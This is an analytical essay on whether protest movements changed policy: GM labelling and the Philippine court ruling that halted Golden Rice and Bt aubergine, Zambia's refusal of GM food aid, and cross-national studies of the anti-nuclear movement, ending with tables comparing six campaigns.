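*GMO and non-GMO labeling effects*, by Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues, examined actual purchases of breakfast cereal, which often contains GM ingredients, and found that Vermont's labels had no effect on demand. Earlier surveys and laboratory experiments had suggested that labels would greatly reduce demand for GM food, according to INFORMS's *Do Consumers Care about GMO Labeling When Making Buying Decisions?* (2023).

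Debate over state labelling bills could change what people bought even when the bills failed. When state legislatures considered such bills, people there searched online for GM topics more often and bought more non-GM cereal. Researchers attributed 36% of purchases of new non-GM cereals to this increased awareness, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why the New Federal GMO Food Labels Are Unlikely to Affect Sales* (2022).

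Those shoppers could already find non-GM food because companies had begun labelling it voluntarily. The best-known scheme, the Non-GMO Project's, began verifying products in 2010, and sales of foods with non-GM labels passed $26 billion in 2019. People who cared about GM ingredients were already avoiding them, which probably explains why the Vermont labels made so little difference. However, cereal is only one kind of food, and the law was in force for a month, although labelled packages stayed on the shelves longer.

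The non-GM market grew without noticeably shrinking GM farming. In 2018 GM crops still covered an area of American farmland about the size of Texas. Labels could have changed what farmers grew only if enough shoppers had rejected labelled food to make companies change their recipes. Too few shoppers did so in Vermont, and the federal rules still exempt most of the oils, sugars and syrups made from GM maize, soybeans and sugar beets.

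## Golden Rice and food aid: effects in poorer countries

Campaigns against GM food did little harm to most shoppers in Europe and the United States, but critics say they did far more to people in poorer countries. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* makes the most serious accusation, claiming that delays to Golden Rice led to the loss of 1,424,000 years of life in India alone.

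### A crop for malnourished children

The human body makes vitamin A from beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots. Rice plants produce beta-carotene in their leaves but not in the grain. Golden Rice has two added genes that restart production in the grain and turn it yellow. In current versions, one gene comes from maize and the other from a soil bacterium.

Vitamin A deficiency mainly affects young children who eat little besides rice or another starchy food. It damages their sight and weakens their resistance to infections such as measles. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014), two agricultural economists, report in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* that more than 125 million children under five have the deficiency. Between 250,000 and 500,000 go blind from it each year, and more than half of those die within a year.

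Breeders wanted 100 to 200 grams of Golden Rice to supply the recommended daily amount of vitamin A. Greenpeace argued in 2005 that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kilograms a day. That figure assumed the child got no vitamin A from other food, and breeders have since developed lines with more beta-carotene.

### From the 2000 announcement to the 2024 court order

Scientists announced the first version of Golden Rice in 2000, just after the seed companies had lost most of their European market. *Disembedding grain* (Stone and Glover, 2016) describes how the industry then used the rice to argue that GM crops could help the poor. Campaigners called the rice a "Trojan Horse" for other GM crops.

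Golden Rice seeds reached the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines in January 2001. They were of a type commonly sold in the United States, so breeders had to cross them with varieties of the type Philippine farmers usually grow. In August 2013, more than 400 farmers and activists tore up a trial field in the Bicol region, according to Solidagro's *International Day of Action against Golden Rice* (2024). The government's rice institute, PhilRice, applied for new field trials in 2017. Regulators allowed the trials in May 2019 and approved commercial planting in July 2021.

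In October 2022 Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others asked the Philippine Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The court issued the writ and sent the case to the Court of Appeals, which revoked the planting permit on 17 April 2024. The same ruling stopped an insect-resistant aubergine that regulators had approved in 2022.

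The judges objected that regulators had no active system for detecting health problems after people began eating the crops, and that no rule required labels. They did not find that either crop had hurt anyone. The court also found a procedural fault in PhilRice's application for its trials. No one sat on the local safety committee in one province as an elected official. One member held elected office in her village, but the application listed her as the president of a rural club. The court ruled that the trial permit and the planting permit that depended on it were both invalid.

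The ruling also halted all new GM applications, but in August 2024 the court limited the ban to the two crops, the Inquirer reported. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case that December, that the ban remained in force, and that government projects to support the two crops had stopped.

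### How a delay became 1.4 million life-years

Wesseler and Zilberman based their estimate on India, where they thought the deficiency was probably most severe. They measured the harm in disability-adjusted life-years, which combine the years lost to early death with the years lived with an illness or disability, weighted by its severity.

Earlier research had estimated that India lost 2.3 million of these life-years annually to vitamin A deficiency, including those lost through the deaths of about 71,600 children. In that research's pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 life-years a year, or 9% of the total. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that India could have introduced the rice in 2002, so ten years of delay resulted in 2.04 million lost life-years.

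Their headline figure is lower because they discounted future benefits by 3% a year, a common practice in health economics. The rice would save 5.57 million discounted life-years over an unlimited future if introduced in 2002 and 4.14 million if introduced in 2012, a difference of about 1.4 million.

The 1.4 million figure is not a count of deaths. If child deaths fell in the same proportion as the total harm, the rice would have prevented about 6,000 a year.

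The economists also asked why a government would pass up such a benefit. At $500 per life-year, and after subtracting the costs of introducing the rice, they valued it at $2.764 billion. They reasoned that officials must have feared some further cost, and calculated how large it had to be to justify waiting. They assumed an average wait of ten years and a 50% chance that the fears would prove unfounded. The option to wait was then worth:

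0.5 × $2.764 billion × 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.0296) ≈ $1.07 billion

The 0.1 represents the ten-year wait, and 0.0296 is the 3% discount rate in continuous form. Approving the rice immediately would be worth $2.764 billion minus the feared cost, so waiting makes sense only if officials feared a cost above about $1.7 billion. Wesseler and Zilberman treat this figure as an indicator of the opposition's "economic power".

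But the calculation doesn't measure what campaigners did. The result would be the same if officials had delayed out of their own caution or because breeders had no suitable seed to offer.

The number of life-years lost depends most on the starting date. Before discounting, each year of delay adds about 204,000 life-years to the loss. If the rice could not have reached Indian farmers until 2007, the loss by 2012 would be half as large. If breeders had needed until 2012, opposition would have caused no loss in that decade. The calculation also spreads the benefits evenly over time, but farmers would have taken up the rice gradually, so less of the loss would have fallen in the first ten years.

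Other choices make the estimate too low. Wesseler and Zilberman used the pessimistic scenario and left out possible effects such as stunted growth.

### Was the rice ready?

Stone and Glover blame much of the delay on breeding. By 2003 IRRI had crossed the new trait into a popular Asian variety, and by 2008 it was testing nine genetic insertions in four varieties. Yet in 2016 the best Golden Rice yielded less than otherwise identical rice without the added genes. Farmers would have had little reason to plant it, and Stone and Glover expected breeders to need at least several more years.

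The added genes can affect other parts of the plant, depending on where they land in its DNA. In one version, they landed in a stretch associated with root development.

Wesseler and Zilberman defended the 2002 date in a 2016 reply to critics, also titled *Golden Rice*, saying that experienced breeders had expected it. They argued that regulation had slowed the breeding. Regulators approve each insertion separately, so a developer usually chooses one and spends years crossing it into local varieties. Lighter rules would have let breeders add the genes to many varieties at once and keep the best results.

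This is a reasonable argument, but it can't explain the whole delay. IRRI did test several insertions, and none had produced a competitive variety by 2016. Nobody knows how much faster the work would have gone under lighter rules, and campaigners were only one influence on those rules.

It is also uncertain how much the rice would improve children's health. A 2012 feeding study found that children absorbed its beta-carotene well, but the journal retracted it in 2015 over ethical breaches. The children in the study ate balanced meals containing fat, which the body needs to absorb vitamin A. Malnourished children often eat little fat and have intestinal parasites. Beta-carotene also breaks down in storage, and in 2016 Stone and Glover knew of no published test of this under the conditions in which poor families would store the rice.

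The rice also has to reach those families. *Golden Rice and technology adoption theory* (Glover, Kim and Stone, 2020) points out that many of them do not grow rice, or are unlikely to plant the varieties that carry the trait. The research drew on surveys and interviews with more than 115 farmers in a major rice-growing region. Stone noted in WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* that the project still needed a company to grow enough seed to sell.

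Meanwhile the Philippines reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means. It distributed supplements, taught parents about nutrition and in 2000 required manufacturers to add vitamin A to common foods. The share of children with the deficiency fell from 40.1% in 2003 to 15.2% in 2008. This weakens the claim that Golden Rice was the only remedy. But progress may have stalled, because in 2024 PhilRice still put the rate above 15% among children under six. Supplements and fortified food are hardest to deliver in remote areas. Wesseler and Zilberman also note that the deficiency remained common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and they cite research that found Golden Rice would be cheaper than the alternatives.

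### The campaigners' share

Campaigners can fairly be blamed for less than half of the delay before 2017. They contributed to strict regulation and made officials more cautious, particularly in India, but they did not cause the rice's poor yields. *Scientific American* was wrong to say that the rice was ready apart from the approval process. Stone, as quoted by GMWatch, called the accusation against Greenpeace "a sleazy sleight of hand", which is too strong for the later years.

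Campaigners have borne much more responsibility since April 2024, when their lawsuit led the court to revoke PhilRice's permit to plant Golden Rice. PhilRice already had a variety to distribute, and says the rice could double vitamin A intake among the poorest 40% of children. If PhilRice is even partly right, the ban has probably harmed some children, though nobody has measured how many. The Philippines' national science academy, NAST PHL, objected that the ruling "unnecessarily delays its overdue innovations" (*766 more national scientists academicians and top scientists signed the National Academy*).

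The Indian estimate is weaker evidence than the estimate of deaths from Germany's reactor closures. Researchers based the German figure on power plants that had operated for years, while Wesseler and Zilberman had to forecast the effects of a crop that no country had yet grown commercially.

### Zambia's refusal of food aid

Critics also blame the movement for Zambia's refusal of food aid containing GM maize in 2002, when poor harvests had left between two and three million Zambians short of food. The United States offered the maize, some of it GM, through the World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency. President Levy Mwanawasa refused it, and his government confirmed the refusal that October after sending scientists to South Africa, Europe and the United States to study the question. Zimbabwe, Malawi and Mozambique agreed to take milled maize, which farmers could not plant,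 but Zambia refused that too.

Zambian officials said they could not be sure the maize was safe for people who ate it at almost every meal, and the country had no biosafety law under which to assess it. They also worried that farmers would plant whole kernels, that pollen would spread the new genes to local maize, and that European customers would then reject Zambian farm produce.

Europe's halt in approvals made the trade worry more believable, but trade with Europe does not explain why Zambia refused milled maize. Zambia sold Europe very little maize, and milled grain could not have contaminated its fields. The government gave health concerns as its reason for refusing milled maize.

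European and American campaign groups supported Zambia's right to refuse the maize and urged donors to send other grain. Some Zambian church and farming organisations also opposed it. Robert Paarlberg's *Starved for Science* (2008), which Wesseler and Zilberman cite, argues that European governments, food buyers and campaigners together taught African officials to fear GM crops. They probably influenced Mwanawasa, but his government had its own reasons and made the decision.

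The World Food Programme had to remove GM maize already in the country and find replacements, which disrupted deliveries. In at least one place, hungry villagers broke into a store of the rejected maize. The mass starvation that some American officials had feared did not happen, and the 2003 harvest was much better. There is no reliable count of deaths caused by the refusal, and making one would be difficult because hunger often kills by making other illnesses worse. The decision surely added to people's suffering, but the evidence does not support claims that it killed thousands.

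### Aubergines in Bangladesh and India

Insect-resistant aubergine shows more clearly what farmers can lose. Scientists gave the plant a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, so that it produces a protein that kills the fruit and shoot borer. The borer's larvae tunnel into the crop, and farmers spray heavily to control them.

India's regulators cleared the aubergine in October 2009, but the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, suspended it in February 2010 after public meetings. Genetic Literacy Project's *Rollout of Vitamin A enhanced GMO Golden Rice in the Philippines blocked* (2024) attributes the halt to serious health concerns that emerged in trials. That is misleading, because the regulators had judged the crop safe. Ramesh cited disagreement among scientists, public distrust and opposition from state governments. Stone and Glover add that practitioners of Ayurveda,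 India's traditional medicine, influenced the outcome.

Bangladesh approved Bt aubergine in October 2013, and its farmers began planting it the next year. *The Impacts of GM Foods* (Akhter Ahmed, John Hoddinott and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial there with about 1,200 farmers, some growing Bt aubergine and others a conventional variety. The Bt growers' yields were 51% higher, partly because less of their fruit was damaged and thrown away. They sprayed less often, and the toxicity of the pesticides they used was as much as 56% lower.

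The trial covered only one season, and insects may eventually become resistant to the protein. But its results came from real farms, whereas the estimate for Golden Rice depends on forecasts. Indian farmers with similar pest problems probably missed sizeable gains. Campaigners also deserve more of the blame here than for Golden Rice in the same years, because the aubergine was ready, regulators had cleared it, and the minister cited public opposition as one of his reasons for stopping it. The Philippine court later halted an aubergine with the same genetic insertion.

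### Who can afford approval?

Campaigners often oppose GM crops because large companies own most of them, but costly approval may protect those companies from smaller competitors. A developer must pay for safety studies before selling any seed, and the studies cost about as much for a minor crop as for a major one. A 2011 survey done for the industry by the consultancy Phillips McDougall put the average cost of bringing a GM trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulation. A large company can recover that money by selling maize seed on several continents, but a public institute that gives away its rice has no sales to recover it from.

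Regulation was a problem for the Golden Rice project from the start. In 2000 the project partnered with the seed company Syngenta, partly to get help with regulatory paperwork. Wesseler and Zilberman say that developing many gene insertions at once would have been faster but very expensive under the rules. At a seminar for Philippine judges, a public health specialist said safety assessment took 10 to 14 years, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). ISAAA promotes GM crops and organised the seminar with an industry association.

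The Philippine market also fits the argument. Companies began selling GM maize there after its approval in 2002, and by early 2024 it covered 709,000 hectares, about 85% of the country's maize land, according to the Inquirer's *Legal obstacles hamper adoption of genetically modified crops*. It kept spreading while the courts halted Golden Rice and GM aubergine, which belonged to public institutions.

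However, those institutions had obtained their permits and lost them because of a lawsuit, not because they could not afford the safety studies. PhilRice has since won approval, in April 2026, for a rice with extra iron and zinc that it developed with IRRI. Patents and mergers also helped a few companies dominate GM seed even in the United States, where approval was easier. Approval costs are therefore probably a serious obstacle for public developers but not the main reason a few companies dominate the industry.

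### Seeds, consent and farmers' rights

MASIPAG, the farmers' network that sued, thinks the public health argument misidentifies the cause of malnutrition. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), it blames poverty, rising prices and falling real wages, which it says new seeds do not fix. Its advocacy officer for Mindanao, Kenneth Cagula, fears that corporate-owned crops will replace traditional seeds and trap small farmers in debt.

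Philippine farmers have some reason to be wary. In 1966 IRRI released IR-8, a high-yielding rice that needed plenty of fertiliser and water. The American aid agency distributed it with farm chemicals from oil companies. When an official from Nepal asked how poor farmers would pay for fertiliser, IRRI's director answered that they could afford it if they could "find the money".

The worry about debt applies more to Bt maize than to Golden Rice. Bt maize seed costs about twice as much as conventional hybrid seed, although an economist at the judges' seminar reported that it raised productivity by 30%. Golden Rice comes from a public institute, and its developers offer the technology free. One of the Bt aubergine's developers told the court that farmers could have bought its seeds from one another. The judges treated this as a weakness, because regulators might lose track of who was growing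 the crop. The close monitoring the judges wanted could make it harder for farmers to share seed freely, a right MASIPAG defends.

The complaint about consent is stronger. In 2017 the government's own anti-poverty commission passed on civil society groups' objections that officials had not consulted the public properly or commissioned independent risk assessments. MASIPAG asked twice that year for a formal hearing. Several provinces have banned all GM planting. *Victory for farmers, people, and planet!!!* (Ballescas, 2024) reprints a MASIPAG statement celebrating the 2024 ruling as a triumph for people's constitutional rights.

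A national ban also takes the choice away from families who would like to eat the rice. In a survey of 333 Filipino adults, reliable information and confidence that shops would stock Golden Rice most strongly influenced willingness to eat it, according to ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026). Shoppers who object to Golden Rice can recognise it by its colour, but they could not tell a Bt aubergine from an ordinary one so easily, so the case for labels is stronger for aubergines.

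MASIPAG now wants the government to suspend the iron and zinc rice as well, publish the safety documents and strengthen the rules before releasing any more GM crops. PhilRice intends the rice to supply 30 to 50% of the iron and zinc that preschool children and pregnant or breastfeeding women need, but it has not yet registered the varieties or tested their effect on nutrition.

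## When protest changed policy: comparisons across countries and movements

A single lawsuit stopped Golden Rice in the Philippines, while the nuclear freeze campaign won millions of votes but did not get a freeze. It is hard to tell from one campaign how much of the result came from the protesters' strength and how much from the conditions they faced. Nuclear power is the best case for separating the two, because many governments planned similar reactors in the same years and faced opponents who used similar tactics.

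### Open and closed political systems

In the 1970s, the same kinds of people opposed nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, and similar alliances of companies and officials supported it. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, Kitschelt (1986) therefore looked to political institutions to explain why the campaigns' results differed.

Herbert Kitschelt, a political scientist, compared opposition to nuclear power in four countries by how easily outsiders could influence a decision and how easily the government could then carry it out. Sweden's political system was open to new demands and good at carrying out decisions. Opponents there worked through the parties, and in 1980 Swedes voted in a referendum on how to give up nuclear power. The French government was closed to outsiders and strong enough to keep building. American opponents could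 speak at hearings and sue, and federal officials had trouble overcoming the delays. West German governments shut activists out at first, but activists could use the courts and the states to obstruct a plant after ministers had approved it.

This account is plausible, but each country is the only example of its combination, so some other difference between the four could explain the results equally well. Later scholars mostly compared the same few countries and tended to leave out public opinion and elite conflict (open disagreement among parties, officials or other powerful groups).

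### Counting reactors that nobody built

In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Felix Kolb tried to fix these problems by including more countries and more explanations. Kolb compared 18 rich democracies up to the Chernobyl accident of April 1986.

To do so, he needed a way to measure success. Several researchers had used the amount of nuclear electricity a country produced, but this doesn't show how much the country had planned to produce. Switzerland got 37% of its electricity from reactors and Canada only 12%, yet Swiss opponents had stopped many planned reactors and Canadian opponents none. Other researchers compared a country's reactors with an official forecast, but their results depended heavily on which forecast they chose. Switzerland ended up with 48% less nuclear capacity than forecasters had expected in 1974, but 19% more than they expected in 1977, when they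 had already allowed for the protests.

Kolb instead went through each country's plans and counted reactors. The score is the number prevented divided by the number intended. A country that intended to have 30 reactors, built 20 and gave up the other 10 scores 33%. A country that built everything it planned scores 0%, and one that ended up with no nuclear power scores 100%.

This is a better measure than raw output, but some of the reactors it counts as "prevented" were probably not stopped by protest. The United States scores 40%. Forty per cent of the 259 reactors that American utilities ever ordered is about 104, roughly the number they had cancelled for all reasons by the early 1980s. The American score therefore seems to include many reactors that utilities gave up because electricity demand had slowed. France scores 0%, even though President François Mitterrand's new government cancelled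 a fiercely contested plant at Plogoff, in Brittany, in 1981. Kolb did not count the small cut in the French programme as a success for protest because the country was heading for more capacity than it needed. Applying the same standard to the United States should make its score much lower.

Percentages also hide how small some of the programmes were. Ireland scores 100% for giving up one planned plant.

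### What the successful countries had in common

Kolb scored each movement from 0 to 8, adding up its local resistance and its mass protests. He rated party conflict over nuclear power from 0 (near-complete agreement) to 3 (a major party actively opposed). He also rated how open each country's institutions were, using six features such as federalism, referendums and strong courts, for a maximum of 12. The figures for seven of the countries show how poorly a movement's strength predicted its success:

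| Country | Movement strength (0–8) | Party conflict (0–3) | Open institutions (0–12) | Opponents' lead in polls, in points | Reactors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 5 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 100% |
| Austria | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 100% |
| Netherlands | 3 | 3 | 5 | 17 | 60% |
| United States | 7 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 40% |
| West Germany | 8 | 2 | 8 | −4 | 34% |
| Sweden | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 8% |
| France | 8 | 0 | 1 | −14 | 0% |

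He then calculated how closely each factor was correlated with success. For party conflict, the correlation depends on in how many pairs of countries the one with more conflict also prevented a larger share of its reactors. Leaving ties aside, the correlation is 0.6 if this is true of 80% of pairs, and 0 if it is true of half.

Across all 18 countries, the correlation with success was 0.63 for party conflict and 0.57 for public opposition. For movement strength it was only 0.34 and not statistically significant. Whether a country already had nuclear power when opposition began also mattered a great deal. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway had none, and all four stayed without it. A government that has not yet spent much on reactors loses little by giving them up, while one that has built several has money, jobs and its own reputation to protect.

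Open institutions made almost no difference in the full group, with a correlation of 0.11. When Kolb removed the four countries that had never had nuclear power, the correlation rose to 0.51. His explanation is that opponents who cannot change a committed government's mind have to obstruct its plans, which is easier in a country with many courts, states and referendums. Evidence from within the United States gives this some support. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in states with more environmentalist politics, so those states were not simply expensive places to build.

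A movement's strength may still matter despite these figures. If strength made no difference, a correlation as large as 0.34 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Kolb used a 5% cutoff, but many researchers working with so few cases use 10%, and by that standard strength would have counted. He also found that the weakest movements achieved nothing, which suggests that some minimum strength is necessary.

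With only 18 countries, a chance event in one country can change the results. Austria had finished a reactor at Zwentendorf when its Social Democratic government, expecting to win, called a referendum on opening it in 1978. Voters rejected the plant by 50.47% to 49.53%, after leading conservatives urged them to vote no. If about one voter in 200 had switched sides, Austria could have gone from a complete success to a complete failure. Sweden does not fit the main finding well, because its parties disagreed as strongly as those in any other country but it prevented only about one reactor in 13. Party conflict and public opposition also tended to occur together, so the figures can't show how much each contributed.

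### How protest reached the decision

Kolb also traced how six countries reached their decisions, because correlations do not show how protesters changed ministers' minds. He described three processes, each of which depended on conditions outside the movement.

Danish politicians abandoned plans for nuclear power because they feared voters. A utility announced in 1973 that it wanted to build a reactor, and the government supported the plan. A national network of local groups asked for a public debate before any decision, and parliament agreed to wait and to pay for an information campaign. In August 1976 the prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, learned from polls how strong the opposition was. He declared that Denmark would introduce nuclear power only with broad public support, and his government dropped it from the energy programme. Parliament formally gave up nuclear power in the mid-1980s.

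Spanish voters changed nuclear policy by electing a new government. The Socialists had turned firmly against nuclear power after Three Mile Island, and they suspended work on five plants after winning the election of October 1982.

These cases offer clearer evidence that voters' views mattered than that activists had shaped those views. Kolb concedes that hardly anyone has studied whether anti-nuclear protest changed public opinion. The Irish evidence is especially thin. Polls found a majority in favour of nuclear power in 1978 and against it in 1982, and the minister shelved the country's only planned plant in May 1980. To show that the public had already turned by then, Kolb assumed that opinion moved in a straight line from one poll to the next.

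Courts were a second way to change policy, and they worked much better in West Germany than in France. A 1976 German law allowed a licence only if the builder had taken every precaution that science and technology made possible. This standard was so vague that judges had to decide what it required. France had no nuclear energy law, so opponents there could challenge little except the paperwork. They sued over more than 14 planned plants between 1975 and 1981 and lost almost every time.

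German courts rarely stopped a plant permanently, and Kitschelt found that by 1986 no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a nuclear licence. But officials spent longer on each permit to protect it from lawsuits. During these delays, forecasts of electricity demand fell, and some utilities no longer needed the plants they had planned. A writer in the German nuclear industry's magazine estimated in 1981 that court orders and changes in safety rules had raised the cost of nuclear electricity from 6.1 to 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour. This is a far larger effect than Ehrlich found for delays in the United States, but the estimate does not separate the effect of the court orders from that of the new rules.

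Disruption, such as occupying sites and fighting the police, also had opposite results in France and West Germany. In July 1977 between 40,000 and 60,000 people marched on a reactor site at Malville, in south-eastern France. The march ended in violence, the movement lost much of its credibility, and the government changed nothing. The main French parties agreed on building reactors and argued mostly about who should own them. But similar violence the previous autumn at Brokdorf, in northern Germany, divided that country's two governing parties. Some of their state branches came out against nuclear power, and the new Green lists soon took enough votes to change the results of state elections. The authorities made new reactors conditional on a workable plan for nuclear waste, and issued no construction licences from July 1977 to July 1982.

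Kolb found no relation between a country's dependence on imported energy in 1973 and the share of reactors it gave up. This counts against the common claim that France had no choice because it had so little coal and oil of its own. The contrast between France and Germany is therefore fairly good evidence that the same tactics can work or fail depending on whether the parties are divided.

### American protest, year by year

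A comparison of countries cannot show whether protest came before or after a change in opinion. Giugni tried to establish the order by following the American environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements from 1975 to 1995. The protest figures came from the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times* and covered demonstrations, blockades and similar events, but not lawsuits or lobbying. Giugni tested whether more protest in one year was associated with a change in policy the next, using government spending on the environment and defence, nuclear power's share of electricity, and the number of construction permits for reactors as measures of policy.

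Protest alone never moved policy in the direction the movements wanted. Years with more peace protest tended to come before increases in defence spending, probably because Reagan's build-up caused both. Protest in one year had no clear effect on public opinion the next. Groups with growing memberships got politicians to speak up for their causes, but this had no measurable effect on policy.

Results were better when protest coincided with support from politicians or the public. Federal environmental spending rose after years when protests and sympathetic statements by politicians were both common. Nuclear power's share of electricity tended to grow less or fall after years that combined protest with public opposition to nuclear power. The peace movement had no similar success even when it had support, which fits Giugni's expectation that governments give way least on defence and foreign policy.

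Giugni's study is the main statistical evidence for the joint-effect model, and it is weak. Giugni ran 25 tests of joint effects. Six were significant at the study's 10% level, one of them in the direction opposite to the one predicted. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results. Each data series had at most 20 yearly figures, too few to control for other influences such as the economy.

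The measures are a bigger problem, because they could easily miss a real effect. Kolb's objection to using raw nuclear output especially applies here, since each year's output depends mostly on reactors that utilities ordered a decade earlier. Protesters at Seabrook in 1977 could not have affected the figure for 1978. Utilities also ordered no reactors after 1978, so for most of the period there were hardly any new permits for protest to prevent.

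Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, returned to the same question with a different method and allowed five years for nuclear policy to change. They identified 30 periods of high or low protest in the United States, Italy and Switzerland. For each period, they recorded yes or no for whether protest was strong, the public was favourable, the movement had allies in parliament, and policy then changed. They looked for the combinations that led to change and found that strong protest was never enough by itself.

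Nuclear policy changed in only two of the eight periods studied, and in very different ways. In Italy, protest surged after Chernobyl in 1986, when most of the public already opposed nuclear power but nearly all the parties supported it. The parties switched sides within months, the last of them just before a 1987 referendum that led to a moratorium and ended the country's nuclear programme. In Switzerland, the protests had mostly died down by 1988. But the movement still had strong public support and the backing of the Socialists in parliament, and in 1990 the Swiss voted for a ten-year moratorium on new plants.

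The method requires researchers to turn every number into a yes or a no, so the cut-off matters. Giugni and Yamasaki code Italy in 1986 as having no allies when they compare movements, but as having allies when they compare countries, although its score is below their cut-off in both. The history of the Swiss case is more informative than its coding. Giugni and Yamasaki conclude that protest was no longer necessary by then, but 15 years of it had helped to make nuclear power an issue for parties and voters.

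This helps to explain a disagreement between the two main studies. Kolb thinks that movements mostly work indirectly, by first creating public opposition and party conflict, and found good evidence for joint effects only where institutions were open. Giugni found no indirect effects, but looked only one year ahead. In Germany the movement spent decades building one party and winning over another, then used both within weeks of the Fukushima accident, so the indirect-effect and joint-effect models can both be right over a long campaign. A test with a one-year gap would detect the effect of using the parties but miss the decades of work that came before.

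### Chernobyl and the fossil fuel industry

Both studies leave out the movement's most powerful potential ally, the companies that sold coal, oil and gas. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that the number of nuclear plants worldwide grew much more slowly after Chernobyl, and that most of the slowdown was in democracies. They asked whether fossil fuel interests had taken advantage of public fear.

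In the United States, fossil fuel companies donated more to members of Congress after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Members who received more of this money were then more likely to vote against nuclear power, which had not been true before the accident. Newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising also printed more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began to speak against nuclear power more often. They did not speak more about other safety issues, so a general concern for public safety probably doesn't explain the change.

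Qian (2023) reported in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* that, among democracies, the slowdown was greater in those with large fossil fuel reserves. In a later version of the study, Wang, Makarin and Qian added evidence from the Soviet Union and China and found that news coverage of the disaster had been greater in democracies.

Donations may partly have followed votes, since companies like to support politicians who already agree with them. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before Chernobyl, and the plants that opened in the later 1980s and the 1990s had been ordered before then. The number of working reactors would therefore have levelled off around 1990 even without the accident. Another explanation involves neither protest nor lobbying. According to IIIEE, an environmental institute at Lund University in Sweden, a study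 of the 70 largest countries found that nuclear power had spread mainly to rich or large countries with fast-growing demand for electricity, and that by the 1990s no such countries were left for it to spread to. That would explain why few new countries took it up, but not why countries that already had reactors stopped building them.

Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, 141 million of them in the United States. They warn against taking the figure literally, and it looks far too high. The American total comes to about 4 million years of life a year. Heninger estimated about 20,000 early deaths a year in the United States if coal had filled the gap, so each death would have to account for about 200 lost years of life. Different assumptions about the number of missing reactors can hardly explain a difference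 that large. A more reliable finding is that countries kept old reactors running longer because they had not built new ones, and that older reactors have more accidents, which means that fear of accidents may have made some accidents more likely.

None of this research measured protest, so it can't show whether campaigners or fossil fuel companies had more influence. But it suggests that fossil fuel companies, as rivals of nuclear power, were responsible for some of what looks like a movement's success after 1986. Kitschelt had considered a related idea, that governments protect nuclear power where they have no strong oil companies to rely on. This fits France and the United States, but West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries, yet both retreated from nuclear power.

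### One researcher's estimates

Harrison estimated the counterfactual effect of protest in all three movements, in percentage points:

| Result | Probability that protest added |
|---|---|
| Europe's halt in GM approvals | 30–50 points |
| Reagan's shift on nuclear weapons | 20–40 points |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 points |
| The arms treaties of 1987 and 1991 | 5–15 points |

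These ranges, which Harrison calls confidence intervals, are guesses, and all except the one for GM crops are based on only a few hours of reading.

The order of the list is still believable. Harrison puts the treaties well below Reagan's change of tone, and the White House papers and Soviet records support that. But Harrison overstates Reagan's shift by calling it a move towards a "nuclear freeze". Reagan softened his language and opened talks, but he never accepted a freeze. The German range seems reasonable for the 2011 protests alone but is too low for the movement as a whole, which had also helped to produce the Greens and the first phase-out law.

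The European range is the best researched and also the boldest. Even its low end implies that the halt had at most a 70% chance without protest, since a probability cannot exceed 100%, and this is despite the distrust that followed mad cow disease. That is plausible because a handful of governments could block approvals and several of them wavered.

### Six campaigns compared

| Campaign | Demand | Policy result | Years taken | Main side effect | Backlash | Durability |
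|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze, US | Mutual halt to testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons | No freeze; earlier arms talks and fewer MX missiles | About 2, to the offer of talks | May have hastened the announcement of SDI | White House counter-campaign | The treaties that followed have ended |
| Nuclear power, US | No new plants; some wanted closures | Some plants stopped; stricter rules; limits in some states | 6 to stop Bodega Bay | More coal pollution where reactors closed | Industry lawsuit against California's law, which failed | California's limit survives; federal policy now favours building |
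| Nuclear power, Germany | Close every reactor | Phase-out laws in 2002 and 2011 | 25 to the first agreement, 48 to the last closure | Deaths from coal pollution; cheaper solar panels | Longer reactor lives in 2010, reversed within months | Reopening is unlikely |
| GM crops, EU | Stop approvals and sales | No approvals from 1998 to 2004, then strict rules | About 2 | Trade and research moved elsewhere | Case at the World Trade Organization | Almost no GM farming since; looser rules for gene editing from 2028 |
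| GM labels, US | Plain labels on GM food | Vermont's law, then a weaker federal one | 12, from Oregon's first vote to Vermont's law | More sales of non-GM food | Expensive advertising; federal pre-emption | Vermont's labels lasted four weeks; courts have since tightened the federal rules |
| Golden Rice, Philippines | Stop planting | Court revoked the permit in 2024 | About 11, from the destruction of a trial field | Probably less vitamin A for some children | Appeal by PhilRice and protests by scientists | Depends on the Supreme Court |

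More people marched for the nuclear freeze than for any other cause in the table, but it is the only one of the six whose central demand no government ever adopted, even in part. Opponents of GM crops in Europe won a halt with small protests. A mass movement in Germany did eventually win everything it had asked for, but it also had help from a party in government and a disaster abroad.

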